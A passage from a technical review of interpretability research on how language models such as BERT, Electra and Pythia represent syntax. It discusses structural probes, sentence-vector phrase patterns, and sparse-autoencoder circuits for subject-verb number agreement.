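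Recovery varies widely between types of link, which an average score obscures. In the five models that Vigneaux and colleagues studied, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, recovery fell steeply as the distance between linked words increased over the first few words, then levelled off. In BERT-base, the probe was best at recovering fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, such as *was* in *was eaten*. It was much worse at linking a noun to the verb of its relative clause, and links between a main clause and a clause with *because* were among those it recovered least well. Distance, its spread and the variety of heads together explained about 74% of the variation. Frequency was not decisive, since passive auxiliaries and *because* clauses are about equally common.

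A structural probe can also reveal structure that it was never trained to find. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained 64-dimensional probes on 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then compared three kinds of question:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
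- "What did she think he ate?"

The lower verb and its subject are one link apart in all three questions, so a probe that measured only tree distance should give the same value for each. At most layers of all 13 models, the measured distance was larger in the second question than in the first, and smaller in the third. The differences were roughly 5% to 20% of the baseline distance. The extra word *to* could explain the larger distance but not the smaller one.

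Chen and Chin suggest an explanation from Chomsky's phase theory, in which a tensed clause such as *he ate* forms a unit that holds its parts together. A simpler possibility is that *he ate* is the most typical kind of subject and verb in the probe's training data. To rule out surface differences, Chen and Chin kept the words the same and replaced only the model's internal vector for the main verb, for example using the vector for *think* in place of the one for *expect*. In 8 of the 13 models, whichever verb they inserted, this moved the distance between the embedded subject and verb in the predicted direction and the distance between *what* and that subject in the opposite direction. The main verb's vector therefore affects how these models represent the embedded clause. Chen and Chin did not test whether this changes the words the models predict.

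## Phrase sequences in sentence-level vectors

The structural probe needs a vector for every word because it rebuilds the tree from the distances between words. Many applications, such as searching texts by meaning, keep only one vector for a whole sentence. In *Are there identifiable structural parts in the sentence embedding whole?*, Nastase and Merlo (2024) asked whether such a vector still contains the sentence's sequence of phrases and the singular or plural form of each. They trained a small network to compress the vector to five numbers, from which it could almost always pick out another sentence with the same sequence. But all the sentences came from one template, and an earlier study of BERT on ordinary text had found mostly shallow properties such as length.

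### Where a sentence vector comes from

To represent a sentence as a single vector, many researchers, including Bolukbasi and colleagues, use the vector of the opening marker token in BERT and its relatives, because attention can add information from the other tokens to it. Others average the token vectors. Averaging ignores their order, but information about word order can survive because each vector already reflects its token's position and neighbours.

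Nastase and Merlo used the marker's vector from Electra, a relative of BERT. During training, a second network replaces some words in a text, and Electra learns to detect the replacements. Although this training doesn't target the sentence as a whole, Nastase and Merlo expected good sentence vectors because detecting a replaced word requires the context.

### Fourteen phrase patterns

Each sentence has a noun phrase, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase. Every phrase is singular or plural, and the verb agrees with the first noun.

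| Sequence | Example | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase, verb phrase | The computers are broken | 2 |
| With one prepositional phrase | The computers with the program are broken | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| With two prepositional phrases | The computers with the program of the experiments are broken | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

The verb's number always matches the subject's, so the verb adds no patterns and the total is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. In a companion study, *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification* (2024), Nastase and Merlo count 14,336 such sentences, an average of 1,024 per pattern. They selected 4,004, spread evenly over the patterns, and set aside 798 of these for testing.

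### Picking the matching sentence

The network receives the vector of one sentence and has to choose, from several other sentences, the only one with the same phrase pattern. For "The computers with the program are broken", the right answer could be "The keys to the cabinet are old".

The encoder first arranges the vector's 768 numbers in a grid of 32 rows and 24 columns. A convolutional layer then applies 40 filters, each of which detects a particular pattern of values in a 15-by-15 patch. A linear layer reduces the result to a latent layer of five numbers. As in a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number and then draws a value at random. The decoder expands these five values into a vector of the original size, and the network selects the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the decoder's output.

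Training minimises

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \cos(\hat{e}, e^{+}) + \tfrac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} \cos(\hat{e}, e^{-}_k)\Big) + \text{KL}$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the decoder's output, $e^{+}$ is the vector of the right candidate and the $e^{-}_k$ are the vectors of the wrong ones. If the output has a cosine of 0.9 with the right candidate and an average of 0.3 with the others, the first term is 0.4. The KL term keeps the latent values close to a standard bell curve, which limits how much detail they can carry.

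The network's output has to match a different sentence from its input, so the most useful information to keep is what the two sentences share. An ordinary autoencoder would need to keep the words, because it has to rebuild its input. Nastase and Merlo describe the supervision as indirect because the network is not given the names of the patterns. But they used the patterns to decide which answers were right, so the network is still a kind of probe.

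The main study has one right and seven wrong candidates, so random guessing succeeds one time in eight. The companion study has seven candidates in all, so chance is one in seven. With eight candidates, a guesser that knew only the number of phrases in the pattern would be right about 35% of the time, and one that also knew whether the subject was singular or plural would be right about 60% of the time.

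| Source of the sentence vector | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Electra, French sentences | 99.9% |
| Electra, English sentences | 99.7% |
| Multilingual BERT | 91% |
| Multilingual RoBERTa | 89% |
| MPNet, tuned for sentence similarity | 67% |
| LaBSE, tuned to match translations | 43% |

(Nastase and Merlo report F1 scores. These equal the share of right choices, because the network selects exactly one candidate each time.)

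Phrase count and the subject's grammatical number can't explain Electra's scores, which are far too high, so the vector must also provide the grammatical number of each prepositional phrase. LaBSE does only slightly better than guessing from the phrase count. Nastase and Merlo conclude that tuning a model to represent meaning removes structural information. This is plausible, since a sentence and its translation should have similar vectors even if their phrases differ.

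The French score raises a doubt about what the network detects. Google trained this version of Electra on English text, yet the network does at least as well on French as on English. French determiners mark number, as in *le programme* and *les programmes*, so a vector that recorded only those short words and their order might be enough. An untrained copy of Electra would be a useful control, because Heap and colleagues' SAE labels scored well even on randomised models.

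### What the five numbers contain

Nastase and Merlo plotted the latent layer's compressed vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together. The sentences formed sharply separated clusters by pattern, even for patterns that differ only in whether one phrase is plural.

They also moved each latent number through ten values while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which patterns the network then confused. Changing the first latent number made it confuse patterns that differ in whether the second prepositional phrase is singular or plural. Changing the second or third made it confuse singular with plural subjects. The latent numbers therefore have partly separate roles. The intervention changed only the trained compressor's latent numbers, after Electra had produced its output, so the result can't show whether Electra uses phrase patterns.

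In the companion study, Nastase and Merlo investigated where in Electra's vector the information lies. In the original network, the linear layer can combine the outputs of all the filters. They restricted it so that each filter output feeds only one latent number, and they placed the filters on six non-overlapping patches. Forty filters on six patches give 240 outputs, each traceable to one part of the vector. The network still chose correctly 97.7% of the time, down from 99.7%.

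They then compared each output's values on pairs of patterns that differ in one respect, such as an extra phrase or a plural instead of a singular. They first used a statistical test to remove 83 outputs whose values had the same distribution for every pattern. For each remaining output, they divided the values into 100 bins and measured the cosine distance between the two patterns' histograms. Only a few combinations of filter and patch showed large differences. Most of these were in the lower part of the grid, and many were in its last two rows, which hold 48 of the 768 numbers.

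Nastase and Merlo conclude that specific regions of the vector encode the phrases, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the compressor can get most of the information it needs from a small part of the vector. Other parts may contain the same information, since BERT's vectors are known to be highly redundant. Setting the 48 numbers to zero and retraining the compressor would test this. The layout of the grid is also arbitrary, because a transformer works the same way if its dimensions are consistently reordered. A patch therefore does not correspond to a unit in the model itself. Nastase and Merlo also did not try other filter sizes.

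### Puzzles that require the phrase pattern

If the five numbers contain the phrase pattern, another system should be able to use them. Nastase and Merlo tested this with Blackbird Language Matrices, multiple-choice puzzles modelled on the visual matrices in intelligence tests. Each puzzle has seven sentences in a regular sequence, and the solver must choose the eighth.

In the agreement puzzle, the subject alternates between singular and plural, the first prepositional phrase changes number every two sentences, and a second prepositional phrase appears from the fifth sentence on. If the seventh sentence is "The computer with the programs of the experiment is broken", the eighth is "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken". Some of the seven wrong answers contain agreement errors, and others are grammatical but do not continue the sequence.

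A one-level system compresses all seven sentence vectors together. A two-level system first reduces each sentence to five numbers, so it has to solve the puzzle from 35 numbers. The scores below are for the French agreement puzzle, where chance is 12.5%.

| Vocabulary in training puzzles | Vocabulary in test puzzles | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words throughout | Same words throughout | 92.9% | 93.5% |
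| Same words throughout | Different words in each sentence | 66.2% | 87.1% |
| One word changes per sentence | Different words in each sentence | 71.3% | 89.1% |
| Different words in each sentence | Different words in each sentence | 77.9% | 60.2% |

The second and third rows are the study's best evidence that the compressed vectors capture more than particular words. A system trained only on repetitive puzzles still solved most of the varied ones, and the separate compression step improved its score by about 20 points.

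The result depends strongly on the training contrasts, as the last row shows. All seven sentences of a puzzle have different patterns, so none can serve as the matching answer for another, and the sentence-level network has to pick its own input out of the seven. When the sentences all use the same words, only the phrase pattern tells them apart. Nastase and Merlo hypothesise that when the words differ, the network can recognise its input by vocabulary and need not learn the pattern, which fits the fall to 60.2%.

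They also used puzzles about English verbs like *load*, in which "The buyer can load the tools in bags" pairs with "The buyer can load bags with the tools". The two-level system solved 80% to nearly 100% of these, usually scoring within a few percentage points of the one-level system. Its latent layer separated "The tools were loaded by the buyer" from "Bags were loaded by the buyer", which have the same sequence of phrase types but give the subject different roles. Vocabulary may help it separate them, since bags are typical containers.

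### What varies most in BERT's sentence vectors

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used principal component analysis to select sentences and then looked for what those sentences had in common, because they did not want to start from a list of expected properties.

The first principal component of a set of vectors is

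$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \operatorname{Var}(v^{\top} x)$$

that is, the direction of length one that gives the widest spread of scores $v^{\top}x$. The second component has the widest spread among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Dividing a component's variance by the total variance gives the share it explains.

Nikolaev and Padó ran 6,507 sentences from a mixed English corpus through BERT. They took the marker's vector after the final processing step and, at layers 3, 6 and 11, the vector of the top word in each sentence's dependency tree. They then read the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences for each of the first five components.

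| Vector | First component's share | First three together | Patterns at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | over 50% | 76% | Noun phrases without a verb, brief replies, quotations, headings |
| Top word, layer 3 | 3% | 8% | Particular verbs, such as *have*, *said* and *know* |
| Top word, layer 6 | 5% | 10% | Length, verbs of speech or creation, imperatives |
| Top word, layer 11 | 25% | 36% | Length, technical instructions, unfinished sentences |

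The marker's third component had a correlation of 0.57 with sentence length, as did the top word's first component at layer 11. At layer 6, the top word's first component had a correlation of −0.62. Nikolaev and Padó found a mixture of surface properties, syntactic categories and text types, although many researchers had expected higher layers to move from grammar towards meaning. They suggest that BERT's training rewards this mixture. One of its training tasks is to judge whether one sentence follows another, and recognising a heading or a short reply helps with that.

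Some of these patterns are syntactic, including the imperatives and the noun phrases without a verb, so not all of them are "shallow". The method also relies on reading extreme examples, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even random directions yield interpretable lists. The correlations with length avoid this problem because they use every sentence. Nikolaev and Padó note that scores in the middle of a component's range may correspond to other kinds of sentence.

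### Large variance and recoverable information

The two findings are compatible, because a direction can explain little variance and still separate two categories perfectly. Suppose sentence length spreads the vectors along one direction with a standard deviation of 10. Along another direction, sentences with singular subjects center on −1 and those with plural subjects on +1, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances are 100 and 1.01, so length accounts for 99% of the total and subject number for 1%. Someone who read the sentences at either extreme of the first component would find only long and short ones. A trained compressor could discard that component and still separate singular from plural without error, since the two groups are 20 standard deviations apart.

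The texts also matter, because the phrase pattern is one of the few things that vary in the template sentences but only a small part of the variation in ordinary English, where sentences also differ in topic, genre, length and much else. The choice of model probably matters less, because the compressor also scored 91% on BERT. Nikolaev and Padó studied what dominates BERT's vectors, while Nastase and Merlo studied what a trained network can extract from them.

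In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) represented each sentence by the marker's vector, the average of its token vectors, or the vector of one token chosen at random. In Electra, the marker's vector has a cosine similarity near zero with the other two, but a compressor trained on one kind of vector also detected the phrase pattern in the others. One possible reason is that the kinds of vector differ by a large constant, which would dominate the cosine but leave the smaller differences between sentences intact.

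The random token is the most relevant case for shared factors in token representations. In BERT and Electra, it gave even better results than the marker, so a single word's vector can contain the phrase pattern of its whole sentence, at least in these bidirectional models. The method failed on a third model, DeBERTa, which handles position and content separately. Nastase and Merlo suggest that DeBERTa's vectors are organised differently, so they may still contain the phrase pattern.

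### Other languages and more natural sentences

*Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the phrase-pattern test on averaged Electra vectors in four languages. The scores were 95.9% for English, 95.1% for French, 91.7% for Italian and 89.6% for Romanian. French and Italian determiners mark both the start of a phrase and its number, whereas Romanian marks number only through varied word endings. English also relies mainly on endings, but Electra was trained on English text, which may explain the high English score.

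High scores in each language do not imply one shared representation. In 2025, Nastase and Merlo cited their earlier multilingual work as evidence that sentence vectors contain cues, such as phrase boundaries and number, from which a trained network can assemble the phrase pattern, rather than encoding the pattern as an abstract unit. The 2024 study had left this possibility open.

The newer data are also somewhat closer to real usage. For the verb puzzles, Merlo and colleagues started with a natural example for each of 30 English verbs, preferably from Amazon reviews, such as "I spritz the fish with low-fat oil". They used a language model to generate replacement nouns and kept those that made acceptable sentences. On two sets of these sentences, the compressor matched patterns with 95% accuracy. The patterns include semantic roles and whether the sentence is active or passive.

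With averaged vectors, the two-level system improved on a simple baseline for agreement puzzles with varied vocabulary, where the 2024 version had done badly. Merlo and colleagues also tried the puzzles with vectors from OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. GPT did worse than Electra on agreement and made more real agreement errors. It is the only causal model tested, so these experiments provide little evidence about current systems.

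### What the template leaves untested

Templates make the labels certain, which is why the later case on subject and object roles also uses them, but they also make the patterns easy to recover from surface cues. In the English examples, every noun phrase begins with *the*, so the number of determiners gives the number of phrases. The prepositional phrases always come between the subject and the verb, and the noun endings show whether each phrase is singular or plural. A network could match patterns by reading these cues in order, without representing phrases as units.

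Testing the compressor on new sentence structures without retraining would help to separate phrase information from surface cues. For example, "Computers with bugs break" has no determiners, and "The computers broke during the experiment" has the prepositional phrase after the verb. Subject number needs a separate test because it always matches verb number in the template, so the compressor may be using *is* and *are* instead of the noun. Nastase and Merlo split their sentences at random, so the same phrases can appear in training and testing. A split by vocabulary, or a control task with randomly assigned patterns, would show how much the network memorises.

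The flat sequence of phrases also doesn't show which word each phrase modifies. In "the computer with the program of the experiment", the last phrase modifies *program*, while in "the computer with the program on the desk", it more naturally modifies *computer*. Both have the same phrase pattern, so a perfect score is no evidence that the vector records the difference.

Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, defined a sentence's shape differently, as a syntactic template obtained by cutting its constituency tree at the second or third level. If the whole sentence is the first level, the second usually contains a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the third contains their immediate parts. Both computer examples have the same second-level template as "The computer is broken". Their third-level templates differ from each other because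 one subject contains a noun phrase and one prepositional phrase, while the other contains a noun phrase and two prepositional phrases.

Felhi used this measure for a model that learns from unannotated text to keep syntax and meaning in separate vectors. The model generates a sentence with the syntax of one input sentence and the meaning of another, and the output passes if its truncated tree exactly matches that of the sentence that supplied the syntax. On these transfers, the model performed about as well as an earlier one trained on 50,000 annotated examples.

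Truncated trees could also extend the phrase-pattern test to natural text. A parser can assign a template to any sentence, and the compressor would then have to choose a candidate with the same template. Length and the number of determiners would vary within each template, so they would be less reliable cues. But the third level distinguishes so many shapes that exact matches may be rare, and parser errors would mislabel some sentences. The templates would also have to record grammatical number separately, because a tree cut above the nouns does not show whether they are plural.

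## Grammatical number traced with sparse autoencoders

Nastase and Merlo showed with their compressor that Electra's sentence vectors contain grammatical number, but did not show whether Electra uses it. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, changed single SAE features in Pythia-70M, a six-layer causal model, to test whether it uses number to choose a verb. They found several plural-noun features whose removal pushed the model towards singular verbs, but hardly any singular-noun features. They conclude that the model marks only the plural and treats the singular as the default. The interventions are good evidence that the features affect the verb, but the conclusion about the default is less secure, because an SAE could give the same result for a model that marks both numbers.

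### Estimating a feature's effect on the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov built on an earlier study of the same model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used four types of sentence opening:

| Type | Example | The next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | *parents* |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | *secretaries* |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | *athlete* |
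| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | *managers* |

Each opening has a partner, such as "The secretary near the cars", that differs only in the number of the noun in the last column. The model should prefer *has* when that noun is singular and *have* when it is plural.

To find out which features are responsible, a researcher can use activation patching. This means running the model on one opening while replacing a single internal value with its value from the partner. If that value is a feature's activation, the token representation changes only along the feature's direction. Everything else stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The feature's indirect effect is the change in the model's preference:

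$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $m$ is the preference, for example $\log P(\textit{are}) - \log P(\textit{is})$. If $m$ is −2 after "The teacher" and rises to 0.5 when one feature is set to its value on "The teachers", the indirect effect is 2.5.

Marks and colleagues had an SAE with 32,768 features for every attention output, feedforward output and layer output, so patching each feature at each token would have taken far too long. They estimated the effects from gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast the preference changes when the activation changes by a tiny amount. The simplest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies this slope by the full change in activation:

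$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Attribution patching uses one set of gradients to estimate the effects of all the features, but an estimate is only accurate if the slope stays roughly constant. For example, suppose a feature has no effect until its activation reaches 1, and then raises $m$ by one for each further unit. Raising the activation from 0 to 3 changes $m$ by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the slope over several points between the two values. Seven of their ten points lie above 1 in this example, so the average slope is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

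Both estimates were checked against exact effects on 30 openings. Attribution patching was usually accurate, but it underestimated the effects in the first feedforward network and the early layers, where a model can first mark a noun as plural.

### A circuit across a relative clause

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. Marks and colleagues built their circuits from the features with the largest estimated effects and the strongest links between those features. The same feature at two different tokens counts as two nodes in the circuit, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error can also be a node.

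To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average preference of the whole model, $m(C)$ is the preference with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with every node averaged. If the three values are 2, 0.42 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.21.

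Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 86 nodes for agreement across a relative clause, having set a high threshold to keep it small enough to label by hand. Some of its features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms in general. A second pathway starts from the same features, adds others that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and carries the subject's number to the end of the clause. This algorithm is plausible, but the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the model's preference for the matching verb form, a measure called faithfulness.

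Averaged over the four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes recovered more than half of the preference. The lower score of the 86-node circuit may partly reflect how faithfulness was measured. The test left the first two layers intact, because features there mostly respond to particular words, so any circuit nodes in those layers could not raise the score. Removing only a few nodes from a circuit eliminated the preference. Removing the reconstruction errors from the layer outputs also severely disrupted the model, so some of the information it needs for agreement lies outside the features.

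*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the apparent advantage of SAE features over neurons depended on what counted as a neuron. In the earlier comparison, circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half of the preference. That comparison had used the numbers in each feedforward network's output, which mix many neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves, in Llama 3.1 8B, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also switched to a gradient method that *RelP* (2025) had tried on Marks and colleagues' SAEs. With both changes, about 200 neurons recovered nearly all of the preference.

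Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found an even smaller circuit in Pythia-1B, where 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal. A small circuit is therefore no longer a good reason to prefer SAE features to neurons. The better reason is that people may find features easier to label.

### A proposed route for "The man I saw yesterday"

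Solinsky and Pakhomov began with a hypothesis about how a model could choose *is* after "The man I saw yesterday":

1. The starting vector for *man* contains a "singular noun" feature.
2. An attention head in a later layer converts this into a feature that it can copy to other tokens.
3. At *yesterday*, the head gives *man* a large weight because the two tokens have matching features for the link between a subject and its verb. It therefore copies the number from *man* to *yesterday*.
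4. The attention layer turns the copied number into a "singular verb" feature.
5. This feature raises the scores of *is*, *says*, *does* and other singular verbs.

To look for these features, they trained SAEs on what each attention and feedforward step adds to a token's vector. They trained others on the starting vectors, on the matrix that scores possible next tokens, and on the vectors inside individual attention heads. Many of these were Matryoshka SAEs, a design in which smaller groups of features must also reconstruct the vector on their own. This is meant to reduce feature absorption. (The paper gives the size of the ordinary SAEs as 32,768 features in one place and 16,384 in another. Only the smaller number fits the stated ratio of 32 features for each of Pythia's 512 dimensions.)

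The test sentences reuse all of Marks and colleagues' types except the simple one. They also include 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, created with ChatGPT and manual editing, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for". These have 11 tokens, nine of them between the subject and the verb.

### Why one verb pair or sentence pair was not enough

A feature that favours *is* over *are* may have little to do with number. For example, a feature for ongoing actions could raise the scores of both words, as in *is running* and *are running*, but raise one more than the other. A feature for the perfect tense could do the same to *has* and *have*. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore measured the model's preference across 367 verb pairs. They left out verbs that the tokenizer splits, such as *upholds*, and forms that are often nouns, such as *houses*.

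For each pair, they calculated the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's. They then combined these values in a weighted sum, with the weight

$$w(v) = \frac{-1}{\ln\big(P(v_{\text{sing}}) + P(v_{\text{plur}})\big)}$$

A verb with a total probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, and one with a total probability of 0.0001 gets 0.11. Common verbs therefore count for more without dominating the result. Rare verbs need a lower weight because the model's probabilities for their singular and plural forms are noisy. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives *shoots* a slightly higher probability than *shoot*, though both are below one in ten thousand.

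Other terms lower the score of an intervention that changes which verbs are likely instead of changing their form. Solinsky and Pakhomov chose these terms after exploring the effects of various interventions, so testing with a simpler measure would be a useful check. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses a larger set of about 1,100 verb pairs but adds up their probabilities, so the most common verbs probably dominate the total.

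A single pair of sentences is also too narrow a test. Pythia-70M has features for groups of people, which would pass as features for plural nouns in general if the only pair were "The child plays" and "The children play". It also has features that work only when other words separate the subject from the verb, and this pair would miss them.

Another problem was that gradients missed some relevant features. Solinsky and Pakhomov selected the 60 features with the largest gradient effects and then patched them. In sentences with a prepositional phrase or relative clause after the subject, this method found three plural features in the first feedforward network. For subjects inside a relative clause, it found only one of the three, even though patching the other two by a realistic amount also strongly affected the verb.

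This agrees with Marks and colleagues' finding that simple gradient estimates are too low in that part of the model, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients would have failed too. In the larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, gradient screening also missed important features in the starting vectors, so Solinsky and Pakhomov patched every feature in those vectors, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama.

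### Normal activation and causal effect

Solinsky and Pakhomov required a feature to pass two tests. It had to distinguish singular from plural sentences in normal use, and patching it had to change the verb.

They measured the separation with Cliff's delta, which is the share of comparisons in which the plural sentence has the higher activation minus the share in which the singular sentence does. It is 1 or −1 if the two sets of activations don't overlap and near 0 if they overlap heavily. They required an absolute value of at least 0.7. If there are no ties, this means sentences of one grammatical number have the higher activation in at least 85% of comparisons.

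For the causal test, they gave a feature in a plural sentence the value it has in the singular partner. The strength of the effect is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B(\text{patched plural}) - B(\text{plural})}{B(\text{singular}) - B(\text{plural})}$$

where $B$ is the preference for singular verbs. If $B$ is −1 for the plural sentence, 2 for the singular one and 0.8 after patching, the strength is 0.6. In other words, changing one feature moved the preference 60% of the way to that of a real singular sentence. The same calculation works in the opposite direction. Yao and colleagues use essentially the same ratio and call it "sufficiency".

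The causal test alone doesn't show whether the model normally uses a feature for agreement. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set feature 961 in the fifth feedforward network to a high value at the end of openings like "The dogs that the cat sees", it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. But in normal use, its activation there depends on the noun inside the relative clause (*cat*), not on the main subject (*dogs*), so the model doesn't use this feature to make the next verb agree with *dogs*.

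### The routes from subject to verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov found three routes in Pythia-70M by which a subject's number can affect the next verb. If the subject is the last word so far, as in "The man that the dog", its number can affect the verb without attention. If other words follow the subject, attention can copy the number directly to the last token. In the relative-clause sentences, patching one plural feature on the subject moved a plural-verb feature at the last token 75% of the way to its singular value.

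The remaining route goes through the word just after the subject, such as *that*. Feature 429 in the fifth attention layer promotes plural verbs at the last token, and a singular feature and a plural feature on this word have opposing effects on it. The singular feature keeps feature 429 low by default. A plural subject suppresses the singular feature, which allows feature 429 to rise.

In all the sentence types, a plural subject acted mainly by suppressing a feature that promotes singular verbs by default. Other features promote plural verbs, but they mattered less. On this account, *is* follows "The man I saw yesterday" mainly because no plural subject suppresses the singular-verb feature, not because attention copies a singular mark from *man*. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not investigate what activates the singular-verb feature.

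They also could not find the matching features in step 3 of their proposed route. They took an attention head that carried 56% of one link between the subject and the last token, and removed the features of its query vector one at a time. The link lost more than half its strength for 11.0% of the features and 11.6% of random directions, so the SAE's features were no more informative than random directions.

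This gap matters because choosing the subject is the most syntactic step in the route. The plural features in the starting vectors and the first feedforward network depend only on the token itself, since that network receives no information from other words in Pythia. They mark *men* as plural whether it is a subject, an object or part of a prepositional phrase. These features are shared factors for a property of words, and syntax is involved only when the model selects which noun's number will affect the verb.

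The evidence for feature 429's role is stronger because the feature also explains a common error. When the main subject is plural, the feature activates on every token of the relative clause, including those where the next verb should agree with a different noun. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but feature 429 favours a plural one. Removing the feature from the last token eliminated much of this interference.

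### Effect sizes in three models

For the comparison with larger models, Solinsky and Pakhomov patched features in the subject noun's starting vector. The table gives the strength of each model's strongest feature, where 0 means the model's preference did not change and 1 means it was the same as with a real noun of the other number.

| Model and feature | Sentence type | Plural to singular | Singular to plural |
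|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, feature 97 | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | Across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | Inside a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, feature 533 | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | Across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | Inside a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, feature 440 | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
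| | Across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | Inside a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

All three features are more active on plural nouns. In Pythia and Gemma, lowering the feature on a plural noun has a much larger effect than raising it on a singular noun. In Llama, raising it has the larger effect in every sentence type.

Pythia had seven or eight features with a strength above the 0.2 cut-off in each sentence type, while Gemma and Llama had between one and three. Solinsky and Pakhomov find this encouraging because it suggests that the method will remain practical for larger models. But the difference may partly come from the SAEs. Several of Pythia's number features in later layers behaved almost identically, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the SAE had split single features into several.

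### Privative and two-sided coding

Linguists call a contrast privative when one side has a mark and the other side is just the absence of that mark. Most English nouns are spelled this way, since *dogs* has an ending and *dog* doesn't. In a two-sided code, singular and plural each have their own mark. The two kinds of coding predict different results:

| Change to the noun | Privative coding | Two-sided coding |
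|---|---|---|
| Remove the plural feature | The verb becomes singular | The verb has no clear number |
| Add the plural feature to a singular noun | The verb becomes plural | The singular and plural features compete |
| Remove the singular feature | There is no such feature | The verb has no clear number |

These predictions assume that later layers do not default to singular or plural. If the model defaults to singular verbs when information about number is missing, removing the plural feature will produce a singular verb under either kind of coding.

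The main evidence for privative coding is the shortage of singular-noun features. In the starting vectors of Gemma and Llama, Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one, in Llama, with a strength of 0.32 in both directions. In Pythia, singular-noun features appeared only in the analysis of long relative clauses. Solinsky and Pakhomov connect this shortage to a long-standing view in linguistics that the plural is the marked number. They suggest that people and models both learn the asymmetry from the language they encounter.

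They also count the difference between removing and adding a plural feature as evidence, but privative coding doesn't predict this difference. If only the plural mark distinguishes plural from singular, adding it should work as well as removing it. Llama's results therefore don't count against privative coding, and Pythia's provide little support for it.

Pythia's asymmetry might arise because later layers respond fully only when several plural features are present together. In sentences with a relative clause after the subject, the removal strengths of Pythia's eight features add up to 3.6, where a strength of 1 matches a real singular noun. Their addition strengths add up to only 0.79. This pattern would result if removing any one feature broke the combination and adding one did not complete it. The features' directions may also overlap, so that changing one partly changes the others. Patching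 all eight at once would show how much they depend on each other.

The shortage of singular features could come from the SAE instead of the model. Suppose the model represents number along one direction, with singular nouns at −1 and plural nouns at +1. SAE training discourages negative activations, although Solinsky and Pakhomov's features do sometimes have them. The SAE could learn a separate feature for each end, or it could build the −1 into a general noun feature and add a plural feature with an activation of 2 for plural nouns. Singular nouns are more common in English, so the second option would activate fewer features overall. The SAE would then have only a plural feature, even though the model represents both singular and plural.

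A researcher could test whether the coding of grammatical number is privative or two-sided by checking where words without number, such as adverbs, lie along the direction that separates singular from plural nouns. The coding is probably privative if these words lie near the singular nouns, and probably two-sided if they lie about halfway between the singular and plural nouns.

Yao and colleagues' results fit either interpretation. They found that number passes through a single dimension of the attention head in Pythia-1B, but that dimension could hold either zero or a negative value for the singular. They also found that Pythia models prefer singular verbs very early in training, whatever the subject. This suggests that the singular verb is a default from the start, though the models may prefer it simply because *is* is more common than *are*. The preference also doesn't show how the models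 represent nouns.

Pythia-70M seems to represent verb number with two sets of features, one promoting singular verbs and the other promoting plural ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe the singular-verb features as less effective in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that a plural subject affects the verb mainly by suppressing such a feature. The privative interpretation is therefore more plausible for nouns than for grammatical number in the model as a whole.

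### What the strongest examples would have missed

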